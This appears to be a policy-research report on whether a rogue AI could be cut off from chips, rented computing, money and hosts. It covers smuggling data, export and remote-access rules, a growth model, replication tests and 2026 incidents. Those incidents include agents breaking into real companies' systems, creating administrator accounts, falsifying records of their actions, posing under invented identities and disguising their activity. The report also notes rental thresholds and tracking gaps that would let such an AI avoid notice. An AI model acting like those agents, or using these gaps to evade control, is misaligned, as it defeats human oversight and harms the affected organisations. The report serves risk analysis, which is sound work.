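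People sanctioned for helping a rogue AI need a way to get off the list after they stop. A 2021 Treasury review counted about 12,000 listings in force and nearly 3,000 removals over the previous two decades. Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo report a widespread view that slow, opaque removal procedures weaken the incentive to change. A Colombian expert told them that some listed people stay in crime because the listing makes legal work so difficult. Someone who hosted a rogue AI might reason the same way, so officials would do well to offer quick removal to anyone who disconnected the machines and told investigators what they knew.

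### What changes without human operators

People who run criminal services make mistakes that lead to their arrest. The founder of AlphaBay, a dark-web market that police closed in 2017, had put his personal email address in messages to new users. Indian police arrested Aleksej Besciokov, one of the two Garantex executives whom American prosecutors had charged, while he was on holiday in Kerala. ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025) reports that he died in custody in August 2025, before trial.

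A rogue AI would not risk arrest by going on holiday or attract attention by showing off a new car. It might make other mistakes, but we can't learn from cases involving human criminals which ones or how often. To the extent that arrests and human carelessness helped to close these services, relying on their record would lead us to underestimate how hard a rogue AI would be to stop.

Arrests did not keep Garantex or Aeza closed, though. Grinex carried on after Besciokov's arrest. Russian police had arrested two of Aeza's founders on drug charges in April 2025, three months before the American sanctions, and a third owner ran the company in their absence. Both services had other people who could take over. An AI's immunity from arrest might therefore add less to its resilience than expected, at least compared with a well-organised criminal business.

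In other respects the comparison makes a rogue AI look harder to stop than it would be. Garantex and Aeza both had close ties to Russia, which showed little interest in enforcing Western sanctions. Russia did make arrests at Aeza, but they concerned drugs. The helpers of a rogue AI that no state sheltered would have no such refuge. Governments would probably also give the AI more attention than one hosting company among many, and might take less than 141 days to follow it to its next supplier.

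Aeza also needed little to recover. Moving 2,100 internet addresses mostly requires changing registry and routing records, and the servers behind them can be ordinary. A large AI model needs accelerators, which are scarcer and harder to replace at short notice. A rogue AI could therefore adopt new company names as Aeza did but might not recover as quickly.

The time a criminal service takes to come back can be measured because the service has to be easy for customers to find. Grinex had to tell Garantex's users where their balances had gone, and investigators could read the same messages. A rogue AI that sold nothing to the public would not need to announce its return. Governments might therefore take longer to notice that it was running again, although it might also take longer than Grinex to find new machines.

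## Market data on chips, rented computing and power

How quickly a rogue AI could recover from a shutdown and how large it could grow depend on the market for buying and renting AI chips. Analysts often measure this market in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. The newer B200 counts as slightly more than two units.

### How far ordinary demand hides a buyer

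An order for accelerators is not suspicious in itself, because universities, banks and games studios all use them. Renting computing in bulk is also normal. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing from cloud companies, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that follows the AI industry.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025, and that about 9 million of these are available to rent. A small part of the Binance money could rent 2,400 accelerators, less than 0.03 per cent of those available to rent. The stock is growing fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents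 of TPUs, the accelerators it makes for Google.

A large contract gives some idea of the price of renting chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. That is $80,000 per chip, or about $3 an hour if the contract lasts three years and $1.80 if it lasts five. A small customer renting by the hour would not get Tencent's terms.

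The supply side is much easier to watch than the demand side. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) note in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that a few dozen advanced factories make the chips that AI progress relies on. Cloud providers based in the United States account for about 80 per cent of the computing in King's count. The American government could therefore reach most of the world's AI hardware through a few companies, if it could tell them what to look for.

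Large orders also attract attention, but it doesn't always help catch smuggling. A broker in China who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 smuggled chips for an electrical appliance company. The order was so big that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the site, but they were checking that the equipment was properly installed.

Electricity use is harder to disguise at scale. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts each, including server and cooling, 50 H100s would draw about 70 kilowatts, which many commercial buildings could supply. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would draw about 30 megawatts and need their own arrangement with a power company. Power use can help investigators find a large site that a rogue AI or a willing host has built. It would help little if the AI rented machines in an existing data centre, because the site would draw much the same power whoever the customer was.

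### AI chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of China's AI computing and 3 per cent of the world's.

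Epoch AI estimated total diverted computing in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This second estimate depends most on the detection rate, which Epoch AI guessed partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted computing is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. This method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

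The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and gives a median of 700,000 chips. The two results are close, but both rely on some of the same press reports, so they confirm each other less strongly than they seem to.

Other published estimates also overlap. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s if the sellers were truthful. From this and other reporting, it estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate into 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also based its model of dealers on the CNAS work, so an error in that work could affect all three figures.

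Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Two alleged schemes account for nearly 90 per cent of the diverted computing on Epoch AI's list, and both relied on companies that appeared to be ordinary customers. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed servers on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither allegation has been proven in court, and Epoch AI's range of estimates includes the possibility that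 none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

These cases weaken the starvation argument, since tens of thousands of accelerators seem to have gone astray despite the small number of manufacturers.

But selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so dealers could advertise them openly to companies that had buildings and power ready. A rogue AI would have nothing like this unless a state sheltered it, so the 660,000 figure probably overstates what it could obtain through smuggling. However, many dealers handled only dozens of chips a month, and an AI that needed a few hundred could do without a scheme like Megaspeed's.

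### Renting what the law forbids buying

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips in other countries instead of smuggling the same models. King estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the total from deals that journalists and companies have disclosed. The upper figure includes everything that anyone could rent, so Chinese companies would reach it only if they rented all of it. King calculates it by taking all the chips sold and subtracting those belonging to companies that don't offer cloud services, those sold to China and those that American AI developers use.

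King thinks the true number is probably close to 670,000, and ChinaTalk's analysts estimate about 1 million. Rental may therefore have given Chinese companies about as much computing as smuggling did, without any false paperwork.

For a rogue AI, the width of King's range matters more than its midpoint. The United States had spent years trying to limit China's access to AI computing, but the top of the best public range is still 13 times the bottom. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance weren't hiding. Cloud providers had no duty to report how much they rented to Chinese customers, and King knows of none that shared the figure with the government. A government that can't count the machines rented to some of the world's best-known companies would have great difficulty noticing a few hundred rented to an unknown company.

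That ignorance is partly a choice, though, because governments could reduce it by requiring providers to report. The evidence from before November 2026 comes from a time when nobody had to check customers, and a rogue AI would fare differently once governments started looking for it.

### Checks on cloud customers

An executive order of October 2023 required reporting on foreign use of American cloud services, a form of know-your-customer check, but the government repealed it in January 2025, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the Commerce Department clear power over rented computing. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, warns that the Senate's version covers customers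 who rent bare machines but misses those who train the same model on a managed platform.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a rule without waiting for the bill. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the threshold as the equivalent of about 750 H100s, so Tencent's 15,000 B200s would be about 45 times the threshold.

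Several details of the rule make it harder to avoid:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one site, so splitting a large order among linked sites does not bring it under the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to check whether their own sites count as linked.
- Chips already installed abroad come under the rule if the data centre later starts using them for restricted customers.
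- Suppliers must keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls its customers. A data centre that can't or won't provide enough information is a red flag that the supplier has to resolve before shipping, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
- Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

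The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to regulate rentals.

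Even if the rule stands, it applies based on where a customer is headquartered and who its parent company is, and a rogue AI has neither a headquarters nor a parent company. If its helpers ran a company in Portugal or Canada, the rule would not limit how many accelerators that company could rent. Renting fewer than 750 H100s would fall below the rule's threshold in any case.

The rule could still indirectly help investigators find the people behind a suspicious account, because data centres that used to take a customer's word for its identity will have to collect ownership records. The rule would matter more if Russia or Iran sheltered an AI and tried to rent large amounts of computing for it abroad.

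### Checks on where chips are

Smuggling is easier to detect if a chip's location can be checked. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring smaller cloud providers outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Signals can't travel faster than light, so a server that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away.

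The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, a small fraction of those in use. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect some sites in person but has not disclosed any penalties for providers that refuse to comply.

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but its decision to require the software weakens the association's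 objection.

Barnett and colleagues rated the technology less favourably in 2025. They thought governments could start tracking shipments and inspecting data centres immediately, but that secure location checks built into the hardware had no working prototype. Nvidia's software is a different and weaker tool, because the data centre's operator has to install it and keep it running.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, and the Remote Access Security Act was not among the three measures Eastland lists. Much would also depend on how the Commerce Department implements the Chip Security Act's tracking requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the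 March version gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose periodic audits over location signals. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, would prefer unannounced inspections.

Location checks would be less effective against a rogue AI than against smugglers. They detect chips that have left their approved site, so they could expose a willing host who bought diverted hardware. But they would not detect a rogue AI running on a rented accelerator, because the chip is where its owner says it is.

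### Whether payment can be blocked

AI safety researchers have argued in an online forum about whether governments could stop a rogue AI from paying for computing. One side thinks it would be hard to stop the crimes that bring in the money but relatively easy to stop the AI from spending it on accelerators. This side also argues that the AI would become easier to detect as it ran more copies, and that if governments could agree on a general slowdown of AI development, they could surely agree to restrict a few rogue agents.

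The other side replies that chips are already scattered across the world with no record of who has them, and that many sellers ask customers for almost no identifying information. One participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each the previous week without any identity check. Some countries might also keep their rules lax to attract AI business. The AI could divide itself into dozens or hundreds of independent groups, so that finding one would not expose the others.

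Even the researchers who think payment would be hard to block accept that governments could keep rogue AIs away from most of the supply. They don't expect such AIs to get even 5 per cent of the world's accelerators, and they think the AIs' position would worsen as governments took more care over new chips. They argue only that it would be hard to shut down every copy, and they add that an AI might survive without being able to do much damage.

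The market data mostly support that narrower claim. Twenty-four H100s are about 3 per cent of the threshold in the November rule, and no American regulation requires anyone to look closely at such an order. The data are less clear about large purchases. Nvidia and the big cloud companies could block a suspicious order for 20,000 accelerators, but the alleged schemes at Supermicro and Megaspeed involved more than that and went on for months. Those schemes had human staff and established suppliers, which a rogue AI would have to find. Whether payment is "easy" to block therefore depends, as with smuggling, on how many accelerators a dangerous AI needs, which the forum debate did not settle.

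### Moving the model and finding machines

A rogue AI that loses its machines has to copy its weights elsewhere and find other hardware to run them on. The copying is quick. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A five-terabyte model would take a little over an hour. Real connections often run below their rated speed, but even at a tenth of that speed, one terabyte would take just over two hours.

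Finding suitable free machines is likely to take much longer. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least two of them and a ten-terabyte model at least 16. The servers also have to exchange data quickly. A participant in the forum debate estimated that a ten-terabyte model spread over 20 such servers, linked by an ordinary data-centre connection, might use only 20 to 25 per cent of their capacity. The model would still run, but it would be slow and expensive.

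Much of the stock that King counts as rentable is already rented. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing in new South-East Asian data centres on contracts of five to seven years. An AI that needed 160 accelerators in one place within a day might face a waiting list at every provider. The November rule could free up capacity for a while, because data centres that fail to get a licence may have to drop their Chinese customers and would then be keen to replace them.

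China's ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Miners run specialised computers that compete to add transactions to the Bitcoin blockchain in return for new coins. In spring 2021, China had a little under half of the world's mining. The government ordered miners to stop in May and June, and the network's total computing power roughly halved by early July. It recovered to its earlier level by about the end of the year, largely because miners shipped machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and other countries, or expanded there.

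In data that mining pools supplied to the University of Cambridge, China's share of mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then returned to about a fifth in September. The Cambridge researchers thought it unlikely that so much mining had restarted in a month. They suspected that many miners had carried on in secret and disguised their locations until they felt safer. The total for the network doesn't depend on the locations miners report, so its halving and recovery are more certain than the national shares.

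The ban suggests that a determined government can shut down most of an energy-hungry computing industry on its territory within weeks, but that some of it survives and the industry can regrow elsewhere in about six months. Several differences make it hard to apply those numbers to a rogue AI.

A rogue AI would probably recover more slowly than the miners did. Mining was still legal in the countries that took the machines, and some welcomed the business. A rogue AI would have nowhere similar to go if most governments were trying to stop it. Mining computers are also easier to move to a new site than AI clusters, because each can run alone in a shed or shipping container with cheap power and needs little internet bandwidth. The machines running a large AI model must hold the model in memory and keep exchanging results, and a cluster for training needs still faster links and better cooling.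 Miners who stayed in business also earned more per machine when competitors switched theirs off, an incentive that a rogue AI would not have.

The main difference in the AI's favor is that miners had to crate their machines, wait for shipping and look for buildings with enough power. An AI could leave its old machines behind and copy itself to others that were already running. If it found enough of them, its recovery time would be closer to Aeza's than to the miners'.

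### Whether an AI could pay for its own growth

Surviving on a few machines is different from growing, which a rogue AI without a patron would have to pay for out of its own earnings. Suppose it buys accelerators through a willing host and spends all its profit on more of them. Let *r* be what each accelerator earns in a month after running costs, *P* the normal price of an accelerator, *m* the price premium and *s* the share of its accelerators that the AI loses each month to seizures, disconnections and breakdowns. Then

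monthly growth = *r* / (*P*(1 + *m*)) − *s*.

This example uses illustrative values of $1,000 for *r* and $30,000 for *P*. Whether present AI systems could earn that much is a separate question. With no premium, an accelerator earns enough to buy a replacement in 30 months, so the AI grows only if it loses less than 3.3 per cent of its machines a month. A 100 per cent premium doubles the payback time to 60 months and lowers the break-even loss to 1.7 per cent a month.

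| Price premium | Break-even monthly loss | Monthly growth if it loses 1% | Monthly growth if it loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 2.3% | −1.7% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 1.2% | −2.8% |
| 100% | 1.7% | 0.7% | −3.3% |

Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One dealer it lists sold chips worth about $50 million for $103 million, a premium of 106 per cent, while another charged only 28 per cent extra.

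Investigators might therefore be able to stop the growth without finding most of the machines. At double the normal price, removing 18 per cent of them over a year would be enough, compared with 33 per cent at the normal price. Restrictions on sales and efforts to find machines reinforce each other, because the restrictions make each lost accelerator more expensive to replace.

However, the result is very sensitive to *r*. If a capable AI could earn $5,000 a month from each accelerator, it would keep growing at a 100 per cent premium as long as it lost less than 8.3 per cent of its machines a month. As a rough benchmark, an accelerator rented out at $3 an hour brings in about $2,190 a month before electricity, upkeep and idle time. An AI that could earn no more than this rental income would struggle to grow, though one that could do expert work might not.

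Growth may also matter less than it seems if everyone else is growing faster. Even with no premium and no losses, the AI in the example would have only about 1.5 times as many accelerators after a year. Epoch AI's figures suggest that quarterly sales of AI computing would be 2.5 times as high by then, so the AI's share of the world's computing would shrink.

An AI that rents machines does not have to save up for hardware, so if its earnings exceed the rent, it can expand as fast as it finds machines. It is also more exposed to the premium than a buyer. An AI that made $1,000 a month from each machine after paying $2,190 in rent would lose its entire profit if providers charged it 46 per cent more.

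The formula assumes that losses occur at a steady rate, which is reasonable for thousands of machines at many sites. But a small AI might have most of its accelerators with one host, so it could go a year without losses and then lose most of them at once.

A state can keep buying accelerators even if they earn nothing. Suppose a government spends $100 million of tax revenue a month on accelerators, pays a 100 per cent premium and loses 5 per cent of its stock each month. It can buy about 1,670 a month, and its stock levels off at about 33,000, when monthly losses equal purchases. A higher premium or more seizures would shrink the stock but would not reduce it to zero while the money lasted.

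An AI facing the same premium and losses might start with a large theft. One per cent of the Binance money would buy it 1,050 accelerators, but even if it spent all its earnings on replacements, it would have only half as many after about 20 months. It would then need another theft, or a government willing to cover its losses.

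## Tests and incidents involving AI agents

To exploit the market for chips and rented computing, a rogue AI would have to obtain machines, pay for them, deal with people under a false identity and carry on after someone tried to shut it down. Researchers have tested some of these abilities in the laboratory. In 2026, AI agents (models connected to software that lets them carry out long tasks) also used some of these abilities against real companies, though their developers had not intended this. No published test or incident shows an AI doing all four together.

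### Replication tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built *RepliBench* to test self-replication, an AI's ability to set up working copies of itself. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover getting money and computing power, copying model weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new machines and staying there for a long time. In some tasks, the model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider or pass a know-your-customer check.

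AISI runs these tests in a sealed environment and simulates sellers such as payment companies and cloud providers where it can, so most of them are not real. It also tests each step of replication separately. A model that fails some of the steps probably can't replicate, so the tests are better at ruling out replication than at proving it possible.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks progress on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The strongest models did best at getting computing power and money, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

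That ranking is some evidence against the starvation argument, which depends on buying things being the hard part for a rogue AI. But a simulated cloud company loses nothing by serving a criminal, so the result is weak evidence of how a real one would treat a suspicious customer.

A 60 per cent success rate on separate steps also implies a much lower rate for the whole sequence. If replication took four independent steps and a model had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. It could try again after a failure, but in the real world each failure might alert someone. AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. It added in a summary of the results that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate.

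By late November 2026, AISI had listed no posts with a newer replication result. The most informative later test comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the steps in sequence by telling a model to break into a second machine, copy a set of weights onto it and start a working AI there.

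Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, installed a copy of Qwen, a model whose weights are public, in 6 per cent of runs. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81 per cent. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4. The Anthropic and OpenAI models used Qwen because they had no access to their own weights. One small Qwen model copied its own weights and also succeeded in 33 per cent of runs.

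The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and when those are counted, only 15 per cent of its runs produced a working copy.

In a separate experiment, the small Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction. The three moves took 2 hours and 41 minutes, whereas the hosting firm Aeza needed up to a day to begin moving its addresses. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports Palisade's view that borders did not slow the copies but would badly hinder anyone trying to shut them down.

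However, the researchers had supplied every machine, each with a suitable accelerator and one easily exploited security flaw. The machines had no other defences, and nobody was trying to stop the agent. A real owner paying for an accelerator by the hour would have good reason to notice someone else using it.

A month after Palisade published its results, Bollinger and colleagues, relying on AISI's work from 2025, wrote that agents could not yet replicate fully on their own using publicly available techniques. Palisade's results make that claim hard to maintain for copying between poorly defended machines, but they don't show whether an agent could find and keep suitable machines in the real world.

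Palisade's agents also broke into their machines instead of renting them, so the experiment didn't test whether an AI could get past a seller. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (Live Science, 2026), outside experts said they worried more about criminals using such agents than about an AI acting alone. If a criminal were using the agents, investigators would at least have a person to look for.

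### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

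The models ran on OpenAI's machines throughout. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took over a cloud workspace rented by someone else, but OpenAI does not describe them copying model weights to either. If OpenAI had stopped the models, nothing on the outside machines could have decided what to do next. The breach therefore shows how much access agents can gain to other people's systems, but not that they could keep operating without OpenAI's machines.

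OpenAI took a while to realise that it needed to stop the agents. They reached the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer. An alert about OpenAI's own systems came on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI connected it to the breach. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family and locked the weights, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

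Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises how many earlier signs of trouble OpenAI missed or did not act on. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test but decided not to stop it. On 5 July, they took a compromised internal system offline. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents had found another way out. The comeback time was about three days, although the agents came back only because OpenAI ran them again.

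Switching off an agent also did not undo its work. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to an internal system. Responders then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. A rogue AI's new copies could similarly use any accounts and tools its old copies left, so investigators would need to remove those as well as shut down the machines.

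METR found in June that agents could not hide a large unauthorised deployment from an active investigation. The July breach is consistent with that finding, because nobody at OpenAI was investigating the message board while the 1,200 agents were using it. But the breach suggests that agents can do a lot before an investigation begins.

The agents also did not have to pay for the resources they used. OpenAI supplied their computing, and outside OpenAI they used other people's accounts and machines. Some tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI told METR that it had not seen any succeed.

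METR's account is limited because the investigators could not run the main model themselves and had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified records of some of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases they saw were small tests aimed at fooling an automatic scorer, not people. But investigators pursuing a rogue AI would depend on similar records and might not know which to trust.

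### A failed purchase and false identities

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of these runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor Irregular had left a connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

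One of these runs is the best available evidence about an AI trying to pay for something in the real world. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was trying to publish malicious software and needed a phone number to open the necessary accounts. It tried several ways of getting money to buy one, but all of them failed. It then found a free alternative and published the software, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the website's automatic checks removed it.

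Mythos 5 could break into a security company's systems, but it failed to raise enough money to buy a phone number. This should only slightly lower confidence that such an AI could easily fund itself, because Mythos 5 had concluded that it was in a simulation and stopped looking for money once it no longer needed any. An AI that spent weeks trying to earn money might do much better.

Agents have also dealt with people under false identities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new simulated network for cyber security tests with an existing one. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

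In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases. Other agents later found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

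The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. The agents acted between 25 and 28 July. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

| Incident | Where the agents worked | Who stopped them | Time until discovery | Payment for hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's research systems, and machines they broke into | OpenAI; Hugging Face cut off their access | 9 days after the breach began | None described |
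| Anthropic's three cases | A contractor's test environment | The runs had ended before discovery; Anthropic halted further tests | Up to about three months | None described; one model failed to raise money for a phone number |
| AISI's exercise | AISI's research systems | AISI | About 3 days | None described |

The three accounts give different impressions of how newer models behave. Anthropic's most recent model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, while the older Opus 4.7 continued. Anthropic found this mildly encouraging but warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases. But in September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

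### What open-weight models change

OpenAI could end the July breach by locking up its model because it had the only copies. Anyone can download the published weights of an open-weight model, such as Qwen, so no embargo can withhold them and the developer can't recall them. AISI adds that users can cheaply undo an open model's training to refuse some requests, and that the developer can't repair weaknesses in copies it doesn't host.

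A closed model would first have to get its weights out of a guarded system, one of the four abilities AISI tests. An open model can skip that step. In some of the Palisade experiments, the agents downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though Air and colleagues had not suggested this.

Public weights also make it harder to say when a rogue AI is gone. Even if police seized every machine it runs on, anyone could download the same model the next day. But the new copy would not have the old one's instructions, records, passwords or money, and would probably behave like any other copy of a public model. Palisade's copies continued the attack because each one received the original instruction along with the weights. Files containing instructions, records and passwords are small and easy to hide, so for an AI built on an open model, finding them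 and freezing its accounts could matter more than deleting the weights. Any weights the AI had changed through further training would not be public either.

The remaining protection is that open models are slightly weaker than the best closed ones. AISI's December 2025 report used outside data to estimate the general gap at four to eight months. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open models will match a closed model released in July 2026 on those tasks between November 2026 and February 2027.

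This estimate covers only cyber security, and open models could be further behind at earning money or persuading people. Even so, the abilities that agents showed in July are unlikely to remain exclusive to a few companies for long.

Once the weights are public, governments can isolate an AI only by denying it machines, electricity, connections, money and helpers. That is hard to do with a small model. The Qwen model that crossed four countries ran on a single accelerator at each stop, far too little hardware for anyone enforcing export controls to notice. Larger open models need more accelerators, so market restrictions could still limit how many copies run.

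### Operating for months under pursuit

The agents in the 2026 incidents worked for hours or days at someone else's expense. A rogue AI would have to pay its own operating costs and replace the machines it lost. Nobody has observed an AI paying for its own machines for months while governments and companies in several countries tried to stop it.

Laboratory tests of resistance to shutdown are much simpler than a real attempt to shut down a rogue AI. Bollinger and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to prevent its deletion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automatic process regularly shuts down some of an agent's services to free up computing power. Such a process does not learn from what the agent does, warn other companies or get a court order. A realistic test would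 require releasing an AI onto the internet with money and letting it try to survive, which would be too dangerous.

The incidents can't show that AI systems would fail at this, either. The agents in July were trying to pass a test and had no evident interest in surviving. They did not copy their weights elsewhere, but that is only weak evidence that they couldn't have. Palisade's experiment overstates how easily AI systems could do this, because it made the machines easy to find and break into.

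AISI and OpenAI could stop the agents in July almost as soon as they found them because they already controlled the systems the agents were working from. AISI responded within an hour of its alert, and OpenAI took its first containment measures on the day it linked its agents to the breach. Investigators who found a rogue AI on machines in four countries would still have to persuade four owners, or four governments, to switch it off.

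## Whether a state would shelter a rogue AI

A government that found a rogue AI on its territory could leave its machines running or protect them instead of shutting it down. The AI would then have the patron that the starvation argument assumes it lacks. Nobody has reported a government doing this, so a forecast must rely on governments' likely motives, on exercises and emergency plans, and on past cases in which governments sheltered people wanted by other countries.

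### What a government could gain

An AI that is good at hacking would be useful to any military or intelligence service. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that branches off a better-known forecast of the same name, Ånestrand (2025) imagines about 100,000 rogue AIs running by November 2026. A fifth of them started with state resources, and these spy, spread propaganda and attack infrastructure. In the scenario, governments like them because their attacks are hard to trace to a country and because they partly fund themselves.

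The numbers are guesses, and nobody has reported a rogue population close to that size. But a ministry could well come to value such an AI. The AI is a weapon as long as it follows the ministry's orders. If the ministry loses control of it but likes enough of what it does to keep it running, it becomes a rogue AI sheltered by a state.

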